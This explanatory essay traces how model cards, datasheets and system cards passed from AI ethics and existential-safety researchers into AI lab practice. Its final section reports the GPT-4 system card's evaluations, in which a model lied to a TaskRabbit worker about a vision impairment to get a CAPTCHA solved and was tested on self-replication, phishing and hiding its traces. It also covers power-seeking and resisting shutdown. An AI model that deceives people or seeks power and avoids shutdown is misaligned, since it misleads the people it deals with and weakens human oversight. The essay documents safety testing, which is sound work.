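# AI ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers as sources of AI lab norms

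## Who are the two groups, and what is a lab norm?

AI laboratories are companies, or parts of companies, that build large machine learning models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When they release a model, they usually also publish a document explaining what it is for and where it fails. They review some projects internally, and occasionally withhold a model or limit who may use it. They began doing these things without a general law requiring them to.

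Two research communities helped establish these practices. AI ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harm AI systems already do in society. Existential-safety researchers work to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they took on a settled form from the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to put AI systems to practical use.

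### AI ethics researchers

The ethics community grew out of a 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, on what happens when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a visit from the police. The workshop's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, drew on a White House review from the same year, which had warned that decisions based on large datasets could discriminate even where nobody intended it. The organisers treated this partly as a technical problem. They asked how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as good and bad credit risks) could lose its discriminatory bias and stay accurate. They also asked for practical ways to test whether existing classifiers complied with a policy, which is close to what researchers later called an algorithmic audit.

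By February 2018 the workshop had become a conference, named FAT\* at first and FAccT since 2020. In a press release, the conference announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees, including computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. One prize went to a study of software that helped screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The study was typical of the field because it examined a system that was already in use and affected people who had little say over it. The MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative helped fund the conference, as did Google and Facebook, whose own products fell within its subject.

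*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), presented at that first conference, tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. It reported that all three did worst on darker-skinned women, a result that an average score would have hidden.

Some ethics researchers already had posts inside large technology companies. Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research when she and Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, wrote their paper, according to its title page. Hanna Wallach, another Microsoft researcher, had been an invited speaker at the 2014 workshop, according to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. DeepMind had a unit called Ethics & Society. Outside the companies, the AI Now Institute opened in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI.

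### Existential-safety researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the existential-safety community to two writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go extremely well or end in catastrophe, and that research on controlling it therefore had to come first. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Bostrom's institution was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky's was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

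Two invitation-only meetings brought these ideas to a wider circle of AI researchers. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats the first, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, as a landmark. The second, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a list of principles. Between the two meetings, in August 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The community had no conference of its own. As late as 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), its members met in workshops and panels attached to the big machine learning conferences. Much of their work also developed outside universities. Both factors make the influence of existential-safety researchers harder to trace through documents than that of the FAccT community, whose proceedings include names and dates.

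*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field a practical agenda of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed systems. One example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, so this research, too, had a place inside the labs from early on.

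Money gave the existential-safety side another kind of access. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, places the foundation within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. In March 2017 the foundation announced a grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that, under the grant's terms, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. The foundation expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade on nonprofits and grants concerned with existential risk, and that the people they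 supported went on to jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The board seat and the supply of recruits are evidence of access, but they do not show that any particular practice came from the people who had it.

The two communities also explain failure differently, so they would want a lab to check different things. In Roytburg and Miller's account, existential-safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, where the system did what its designers asked but they had asked for the wrong thing. Ethics researchers tend to look at the society in which people built and used the system, and at the old inequalities it repeats on a larger scale. An ethics researcher will ask a lab for error rates by sex and skin colour, while an existential-safety researcher will ask what the model could do if it pursued a goal nobody meant to give it.

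### Why the labels fit badly

The two groups are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", but neither name is accurate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in moral philosophy, so the safety side has an ethics too. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that someone the police wrongly arrest because of a faulty algorithm has no safety problem. "Near-term" and "long-term" are also inaccurate, because discrimination will be around for a long time and a loss of control over AI might come soon.

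The word "safety" has also changed its meaning more than once. David Krueger, who describes himself as a long-standing member of the existential-safety community, traces the changes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. Around 2015, he writes, people who worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety", which also covered ordinary matters such as preventing crashes by self-driving cars. He regards this as an attempt to make the worry respectable, and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. It worked well enough that insiders later needed a narrower term, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. Some also spoke of "short-term safety", which grouped fairness research with work on things like self-driving cars, although the two fields were almost entirely separate. More recently, "AI safety" has again become shorthand for the existential kind, and some organisations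 have switched to "AI security" after political attacks on the older term.

Krueger's reading of motives is one insider's recollection, but the 2016 paper is at least consistent with it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that nobody needed extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss accidents productively. They distinguished their work from that of what they called the "futurist community" of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and they listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems on which they hoped for common work. A reader who knew only the text might not classify it as existential-risk research. It belongs in that category because the field later adopted its five problems as an agenda.

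The term "ethics" was used just as broadly. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), now considered one of the two main venues of AI ethics, initially included both groups. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as sponsors, alongside IBM and DeepMind's ethics unit. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The next morning, a session on value alignment included a paper on whether an AI system would accept correction, and a session on bias and fairness followed immediately under the same chair.

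Some individuals also worked with both groups. Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer of MIRI while co-chairing a committee on superintelligence in an ethics initiative of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body (Future of Life Institute, 2019). The ethicist Wendell Wallach edited *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, which presents the findings of a project at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The Future of Life Institute funded the project, and Stuart Russell and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, contributed to it. Such cases were a minority. By Roytburg and Miller's count, more than 80% of collaborations stay within one group, though 51% of authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

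Many people fit neither description. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in 2026, they offered four categories instead of the two labels: technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative. Twenty-five people chose governance. Most of the sample worked in universities, so the figure can't be applied to the labs' policy teams, where a lawyer, a former civil servant or a security engineer may write the rules for a release without having published in either field. In a 2023 post that OODA Loop reprinted, the linguist Emily Bender called the picture of a "schism" between safety and ethics ahistorical. McQue's (2026) guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides.

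Contemporaries still sorted organisations into groups, including in university teaching. Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, a reading list from about 2018, puts MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute under "AI Safety", the FAT\* conference under "Fairness, Bias, Transparency", and AI Now and DeepMind's ethics unit under "AI and Society". Because the vocabulary shifted, the word "safety" or "ethics" in a lab's document cannot by itself show where a practice came from. Establishing that requires tracing the practice's lineage, meaning the chain of people, papers and institutions through which it reached the labs.

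### What counts as a lab norm

A lab norm is a practice that people expect AI developers to follow, and criticise them for omitting, whether or not a law requires it. A model card, for example, is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Publishing one is a norm if researchers, journalists or customers ask where it is when a lab releases a large model without it, but only a habit of certain labs if nobody notices.

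A regulator or a court can punish a company that breaks a law, whereas a company that breaks a norm faces bad press, unhappy staff or wary customers. The same practice can be both a norm and a legal requirement. A legislature may require something that labs already do, and critics may still expect more than the statute demands.

Published principles are easy to mistake for norms. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from the Asilomar meeting, according to *Activism by the AI Community*, and various organisations followed with more than a dozen sets of their own. But a principle such as "AI systems should be safe" doesn't specify any action, so a company can endorse it and change nothing, and a critic will struggle to identify what the company failed to do. Outsiders can tell whether a company has done what it promised only if there is a procedure and someone responsible for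 carrying it out.

A lab's decision to withhold a model starts to work as a norm when the next lab with a similar model has to explain why it did not do the same. One such decision does not make a norm by itself, because the lab may have had reasons specific to that model or to the circumstances at the time.

The definition leaves some room for argument. Critics differ in what they expect, so some may object to a missing bias test and others to a missing test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. A lab can also comply in form only, by publishing a document with very little in it. It is also hard to date when a practice became a norm. The first example of the practice is usually easy to find, but the first complaint about its absence is better evidence and often hard to find.

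Three kinds of lab practice meet the definition to varying degrees: documentation, review and release. Documentation covers model cards, datasheets (which record how a dataset was made and what it contains) and system cards, which are longer and describe a deployed product, its safeguards and its remaining risks. Review includes internal ethics committees, audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm. It also includes frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which model abilities would trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Release practices include limits on who gets access and staged release, in which a lab publishes successively larger or more capable versions so that people can study the risks between steps.

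### Four kinds of credit

Responsibility for such a practice can be divided into four questions: who first proposed it (origin), who got the labs to use it (adoption), who decided what it covers (content), and who kept it in force when it became expensive or inconvenient (persistence). Adoption may take a campaign, a job inside the company or a threat to its reputation. Content includes, for instance, which tests a document must report.

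Different people can be responsible for proposing a norm, getting it adopted, working out its content and making it last. One example is the mark on a cargo ship's hull that shows how deeply the ship may be loaded. In English it is called the Plimsoll line, after Samuel Plimsoll, the member of parliament whose campaign led Britain to make such a mark compulsory in 1876. Of these four roles, Plimsoll deserves credit only for its adoption. The shipowner James Hall had been pressing for a load line before him. The 1876 law let each owner decide where to paint the mark, which made it nearly worthless. Benjamin Martell and his fellow surveyors at Lloyd's Register supplied the useful content by working out tables of safe loading depths, which Parliament made the basis of a fixed line in 1890. The mark lasted in large part because officials enforced it and governments agreed on an international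 version in 1930.

Claims about AI labs need the same sorting. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper sharply critical of the existential-safety community, says that this community's way of assessing catastrophic harm has shaped the frontier safety frameworks that developers publish. The claim carries some weight because it comes from an opponent. However, it concerns the frameworks' content and doesn't establish who first thought of them, who persuaded the companies to write them, or who has made the companies follow them since.

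## Where did published model documentation come from?

Model documentation is the easiest lab norm to trace, because the companies that adopted it often named their sources. It began with a 2018 proposal for describing datasets. Later that year, a second group of researchers applied the idea to trained models, and their template developed into the "system cards" that the largest labs now publish with their releases.

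### Datasheets for datasets

A machine learning model learns from a dataset, such as a collection of labelled photographs, and takes on the dataset's gaps and errors. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the field had no standard way to record how a dataset was created. The researchers proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, and posted a first draft of the paper on 23 March 2018, a month after the first FAT\* conference.

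*Datasheets for Datasets* took its name and idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet with every component, however simple, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because real components don't behave exactly as textbooks describe. Each type of capacitor (a component that stores electric charge), for example, has its own imperfections, and which of them matter depends on the circuit. Gebru and colleagues argued that a skewed dataset can disrupt a machine learning system, just as a faulty capacitor can disrupt a whole device. Their examples included the *Gender Shades* result on darker-skinned women and a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it amplified gender bias in the technology industry.

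"Datasheets for Datasets" drew a second parallel with medicine. Drug companies had long tested new drugs on groups that were too narrow, and some of those drugs turned out to be more dangerous or less effective for people of another age, sex or race. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to publish trial results for each subgroup. The idea that an average can hide harm to a minority became central to model cards, which were introduced a few months after the datasheets paper.

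A datasheet consists of answers to several dozen questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some questions are technical, such as whether the data are a representative sample of some larger set. Others concern the people involved: who paid for the work, what the crowdworkers earned, and whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw. Dataset makers are supposed to read all the questions before collecting anything, while the answers can still change what they do. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues opposed generating datasheets automatically and worded the questions so that a plain yes or no would not be enough.

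The datasheet questions changed considerably over about a year of testing. The researchers first filled in datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers moved them to the relevant stages of the work. After a review by outside lawyers, the researchers stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts from which a reader could judge. Company staff and lawyers therefore helped shape the datasheet's content.

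"Datasheets for Datasets" was largely a product of industry. All seven authors worked at Microsoft for at least part of the project, although Kate Crawford also belonged to the AI Now Institute. Gebru and colleagues reported that by January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets inside product teams, and that Google had published a lighter version, a "data card", with its Open Images dataset. They also acknowledged that a datasheet takes time to write and may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

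Other researchers proposed similar documentation in 2018. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which might record, for instance, the native language of the people who labelled the text. A team at IBM proposed FactSheets to describe a whole AI service, modelled on the declarations of conformity that suppliers in other industries issue. A third proposal was a "nutrition label" for datasets. A later documentation framework from Harvard's Shorenstein Center cites 28 works that propose or evaluate ways of documenting datasets, models or AI systems, half of them on datasets alone. With so many people working on the idea, some form of standard documentation would probably have emerged without any one of these papers, though that doesn't explain which form the labs adopted.

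### The model card

In October 2018 a group based mainly at Google extended the idea from data to models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) recommended that anyone who releases a trained model publish a one- to two-page record with it. The group described these model cards as a complement to datasheets. Gebru, by then at Google, was one of the nine authors. They presented the paper at FAT\* in January 2019.

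Mitchell and colleagues objected that people learned about systematic errors too late. Joy Buolamwini had to use commercial face recognition to discover that it failed to detect her face, and she measured the problem afterwards. Any documentation that came with such products contained very little about how well they worked for different people. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to test for these differences and publish the results at release, so that a hospital or a software company could compare models before choosing one. They also hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy.

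The template has nine sections. The table shows its general instructions beside the entries from the first of the paper's two worked examples, a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
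| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope | Cartoon smiles on photographs, descriptions for blind people; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Gender and age |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and reasons for choosing them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Data used for testing | Test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs |
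| Training data | Data used for training, as far as the developer can disclose it | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Images and labels of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

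The "Intended use" section includes a list of uses the model is not meant for, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took partly from warning labels on food and toys. For the "Training data" section, they asked only for basic details, such as how different groups were represented, if the data was proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

The smile detector's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for any other group. The detector also missed more real smiles among men as a whole, giving them a higher false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model would be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, such as when picking out fun moments from an album.

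The second worked card covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a tool from the company Jigsaw that scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. This card compares results across words instead of groups of people. The testers inserted terms such as "gay" into template sentences and measured how well the classifier separated toxic sentences from harmless ones for each term. The first version performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. By the fifth version, after work to reduce the bias, performance was much more even across terms. Mitchell and colleagues argued that a card with every release might help teams find such faults earlier. Jigsaw also used the escape clause in this card, describing the training data only in outline because they were proprietary.

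### How an average hides a group

Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group or condition, is the part of the model card that comes most directly from fairness research. To see why it matters, consider an invented example in which a developer tests a face classifier on 1,000 photographs and it gets 30 wrong. The developer can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy.

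| Group (invented numbers) | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The overall error rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3%

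Darker-skinned women make up only a twentieth of the test, so their results hardly affect the program's overall accuracy. If the program failed on every one of them, its overall accuracy would still be 93.5%.

Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time can still hide a high error rate. Women as a whole have 21 errors in 350 photographs, or 6%, and darker-skinned people have 20 in 300, or just under 7%. Both rates are far below the 30% for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for "intersectional" results, which combine two or more characteristics. They borrowed the concept from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired both women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories, so Black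 women had no chance of a job.

Error rates are harder to estimate precisely for small groups. With 15 errors in 50 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The program is clearly worse for this group, but how much worse is uncertain, and only more photographs would narrow the range. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to publish such intervals. They also acknowledged that labeling the people in the test data by race or gender is sensitive and sometimes contested. They preferred labels that people had chosen for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

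Developers also have to choose which errors to count. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about missing a suspect, while the people under surveillance care about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommended listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer had prioritized.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's first borrowing from this work was small. In early 2019, when the lab had published only the smallest version of its text-generating model GPT-2 as the first step of a staged release, Jeff Wu added a section of warnings to the README, the introductory page of the model's public code. The section covered biased and inaccurate training data and the model's poorly understood worst-case behaviour, and included advice to users to label its output as synthetic. In the note accompanying the change, *update readme with usage caveats and calls for research*,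 Wu described the new text as "loosely inspired in part" by Mitchell and colleagues. He added that such sections could be good practice for other open-source research with broad applications.

By August 2019 OpenAI had expanded the warnings into a full model card. The *GPT-2 model card* (2019) opens by acknowledging that it was "inspired by" the Mitchell paper, and uses many of the same headings. OpenAI advised against any use that required the text to be true, and against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people until the deployer had studied the relevant biases. In November, when it released the largest version, OpenAI added the results of tests for gender, racial and religious bias, which found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions. It also reported a detector that recognised GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy.

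That bias result compares two models with each other, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had asked for a comparison of how one model performs for different groups of people. The reason may be partly technical. A tester can count mistakes in detecting smiles because a photograph either shows one or does not, but a text generator has no single right answer. OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to know which testing procedures could reveal the model's full capabilities. The headings were easier to reuse for a different kind of model than the measurements were.

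Model cards soon became routine at OpenAI. The GPT-3 repository includes one. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for a program that summarises text again credits Mitchell and colleagues, and also a paper by Eun Seo Jo and Gebru on what machine learning could learn from archives. OpenAI had built that program to study training with human feedback as a way of making models pursue what people actually want, a concern much closer to the existential-safety agenda, but the documentation format came from FAT\*. OpenAI's *Model Card* for a component of its image generator DALL·E, released in February 2021, acknowledges the same two papers.

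Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, extended documentation from individual models to whole systems. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, published on 23 February 2022, called model cards "a broadly accepted standard for model documentation" but argued that they gave an incomplete picture. A product usually contains several models, along with ordinary software and human reviewers, and one image classifier may help remove harmful posts in one place and recommend posts in another. Instagram's Equity team, building on its earlier model cards, launched a pilot covering the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed.

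In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the accompanying technical paper, Procope, Cheema and colleagues described how a system card works. A reader starts with a diagram of the whole system, opens the model card for any component, and can follow a sample input through each step. The researchers named datasheets, model cards, FactSheets, data statements and nutrition labels as their inspiration. They also foresaw that systems would change faster than people updated the descriptions, and that too much detail could help an attacker. Both problems still affect such documents. In June 2023 Meta (2023) published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram.

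The name "system card" is weak evidence of a document's lineage by itself. Within a week of Meta's announcement, *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) used the name for something else. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) describes their card as a scorecard for formal audits of systems that help governments make decisions. OpenAI's later documents look much more like Meta's idea, and cite Meta.

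In April 2022 OpenAI released a preview of DALL·E 2, an improved image generator, with a document on its risks and limitations. According to its opening, as copied in the AI Incident Database, the document gives initial findings on potential risks and on the measures OpenAI had taken against them. A press article in the same database quotes a worry that even a harmless preview might prompt others to invest more in the technology. That worry has no obvious place in the original nine sections. OpenAI later treated the document as a system card, linking to it under that file name in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

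OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) covers the lab's newest language model at the time and a range of risks well beyond those in the 2018 template. In the first footnote, OpenAI acknowledges "inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards" and cites Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's announcement, and the DALL·E 2 document together. OpenAI repeated the footnote in its *GPT-4V System Card* (2023), on the model's ability to interpret images, and in the DALL·E 3 card. It was still publishing system cards in September 2026, when it issued the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

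Other companies adopted the practice under various names. Amazon's cloud business introduced "AI Service Cards" in 2022, starting with three products, including face matching. Anthropic publishes system cards. Google DeepMind often keeps the older term "model card", though Samadi notes that these documents contain a good deal about the safety of the whole system.

### How completely developers fill in the cards

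Model cards spread far beyond the large labs through Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and which gives users guidelines for writing a card. A modified version of OpenAI's card for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, appears there. The largest study of what these cards contain, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined all 74,970 models on the platform on 1 October 2022. Some of the researchers worked at Hugging Face.

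Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Liang and colleagues used a keyword search program to identify which sections each card included, and compared all the cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
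| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to explain how they had built a model than how well it worked or where it failed, and the gap widened over time. Training sections became more common, while limitations and evaluation sections became rarer. The evaluation sections that did exist tended to give one aggregate score for the whole test set. The template therefore spread widely on Hugging Face without the disaggregated results that had been its main purpose. A keyword search can't distinguish a careful section from a careless one, so these figures are weak evidence of quality.

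Environmental impact was the only other section that became more common, and it was mostly there because of automation. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 contained text that matched the output of model-building tools. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automatic documentation because it spares the author from thinking. In this case, automation at least produced a carbon figure that developers would probably have left out.

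Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model card affects a model's popularity. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models they had left alone. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group, though Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. With so few models and such different results, the experiment gives only weak evidence that good documentation increases downloads.

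The census is now old, and the shares may have changed since. By March 2023 the number of models on the platform had almost doubled, to 145,306. The census also covers mostly small developers, so a better comparison for the large labs is Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4*, a transparency report from May 2024 that scores the company on what it disclosed. The Stanford researchers could quote the GPT-4 system card on how OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of the training data, but they entered "Not disclosed" for whether the data were under copyright. Scoring a company on what it leaves out treats disclosure as something outsiders expect, which is close to the definition of a lab norm.

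Datasheets have fared worse than model cards in this respect. Developers can publish test results without revealing where their data came from, and the 2018 template allowed this. Researchers have kept refining the datasheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few additional questions about security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet, which suggests that datasheets are not yet universal.

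### What the citations prove

There is strong evidence that published model documentation came from AI ethics researchers. OpenAI credited Mitchell and colleagues in successive documents over four years, and its GPT-2 model card uses headings that match theirs. Mitchell and colleagues in turn credited the datasheet. These ethics researchers, who worked mainly at Microsoft and Google, adapted the idea for machine learning and published the model card at the ethics community's conference. They acknowledged that the general idea was older and came from electrical engineers and drug regulators.

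The trail also shows that OpenAI adopted the practice, and roughly when. From the README of early 2019 to the GPT-4 card, the trail has no long gap in which OpenAI might have dropped the idea and reinvented it. It doesn't show who inside the company argued for the cards, or whether anybody argued against them. It also doesn't show how much the authors took from each source, because the footnote lists three references without indicating which mattered most.

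It is harder still to show that the Mitchell paper caused OpenAI to document its models, because that requires knowing what OpenAI would have done without it. A citation isn't enough, since authors cite work that changed their minds but also work that they found after deciding, or that reviewers and colleagues expect to see. The companies also had other reasons to publish. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI connected publication with voluntary commitments it had made to the White House. AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud business, said that customers were asking for transparency. Popular Science's *Meta's New 'System Cards' Make Instagram's AI Algorithm a Little Less Mysterious* (2022) noted that Meta's announcement followed months of regulatory attention.

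These pressures can explain why a company wanted to publish something, but the 2018 template remains the best explanation for why the document had sections on intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Wu's note is the most direct evidence of the template's influence, because he wrote it while making the change and gave his reason, though he credited the paper only loosely and in part.

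## What did existential-safety researchers change in that documentation?

The 2018 model card recorded how often a model made mistakes for different groups of people. Existential-safety researchers added a question about the worst thing a model could do or help someone do. OpenAI addressed that question in part of its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, and the largest labs have since moved it close to the front of their documents. Meanwhile, most of them disclose very little about training data, which the early documentation was supposed to describe.

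### The GPT-4 system card

From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to look for faults in early versions of GPT-4, a practice called red teaming. Some worked on fairness and others on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The rest came from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI acknowledged that the way it recruited them probably skewed the testing towards risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

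The card lists twelve kinds of risk. The table sorts them by the works OpenAI cites under each heading and by who did the testing.

| Risk heading | Main source | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Ethics research | Cites work on bias, including a well-known FAccT paper |
| Harmful content | Ethics research, in part | Cites work on language models' social harms and on filters that penalise minorities |
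| Risky emergent behaviours | Existential-safety research | Cites Bostrom; the Alignment Research Center did the test |
| Acceleration | Existential-safety research | Cites a Future of Humanity Institute paper on AI races |
| Hallucinations | Neither | Technical research on false statements in generated text |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Neither | Political science and security studies |
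| Weapons proliferation | Neither | Arms control; definitions from NATO and the US Department of Commerce |
| Privacy | Neither | Research on extracting personal data from models |
| Cybersecurity | Neither | Outside security experts |
| Interactions with other systems | Neither | A chemistry test with added software tools |
| Economic impacts | Neither | Labour economics |
| Overreliance | Neither | Research on how people use software |

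Ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers each account for two of the card's headings, and eight come mainly from other fields. Some of these placements are debatable, since ethics researchers also study privacy and overreliance, and existential-safety researchers worry about biological weapons. Even so, much of the card came from computer security, arms control and economics.

The section on representation, allocation and quality of service is closest to the 2018 template. It covers how a model portrays groups of people, how it affects who gets jobs or other resources, and how well it works for different users. OpenAI cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others criticised the race to build ever larger language models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 still reinforced stereotypes, and that some versions hedged on whether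 women should be allowed to vote.

Most of the evidence in that section is examples like this one. OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4 worked less well in some languages, and said that anyone using it to allocate opportunities should test it across groups, but the section has no table of results by group. The card's measurements of harmful output are averages. For instance, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These averages don't show which groups the toxic text was about, which a reader of Mitchell and colleagues would also want to know.

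"Risky emergent behaviors" are abilities that appear in more powerful models without anyone specifying them. OpenAI was particularly concerned about long-term planning and "power-seeking", meaning the pursuit of resources and influence. It cited Bostrom in arguing that more resources help with almost any goal, and that a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off first. A capable system might therefore seek power and resist shutdown even if its designers gave it a harmless goal.

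To test for this, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then gave this program a rented server and a small amount of money, and investigated whether it could earn more, set up further copies and become more robust. It also tried the model on other tasks, such as sending a phishing message to a particular person and hiding its traces on a server.

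In one task, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

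In preliminary experiments, ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat the experiments on the final version, with its own fine-tuning, to reach a reliable judgement. OpenAI published the card and released GPT-4 before ARC had done so.

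The "acceleration" section covers a risk that no test of the model can measure. OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would push competitors to hurry and lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how different release plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would both reduce the risk. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly, it said, because it feared a race.

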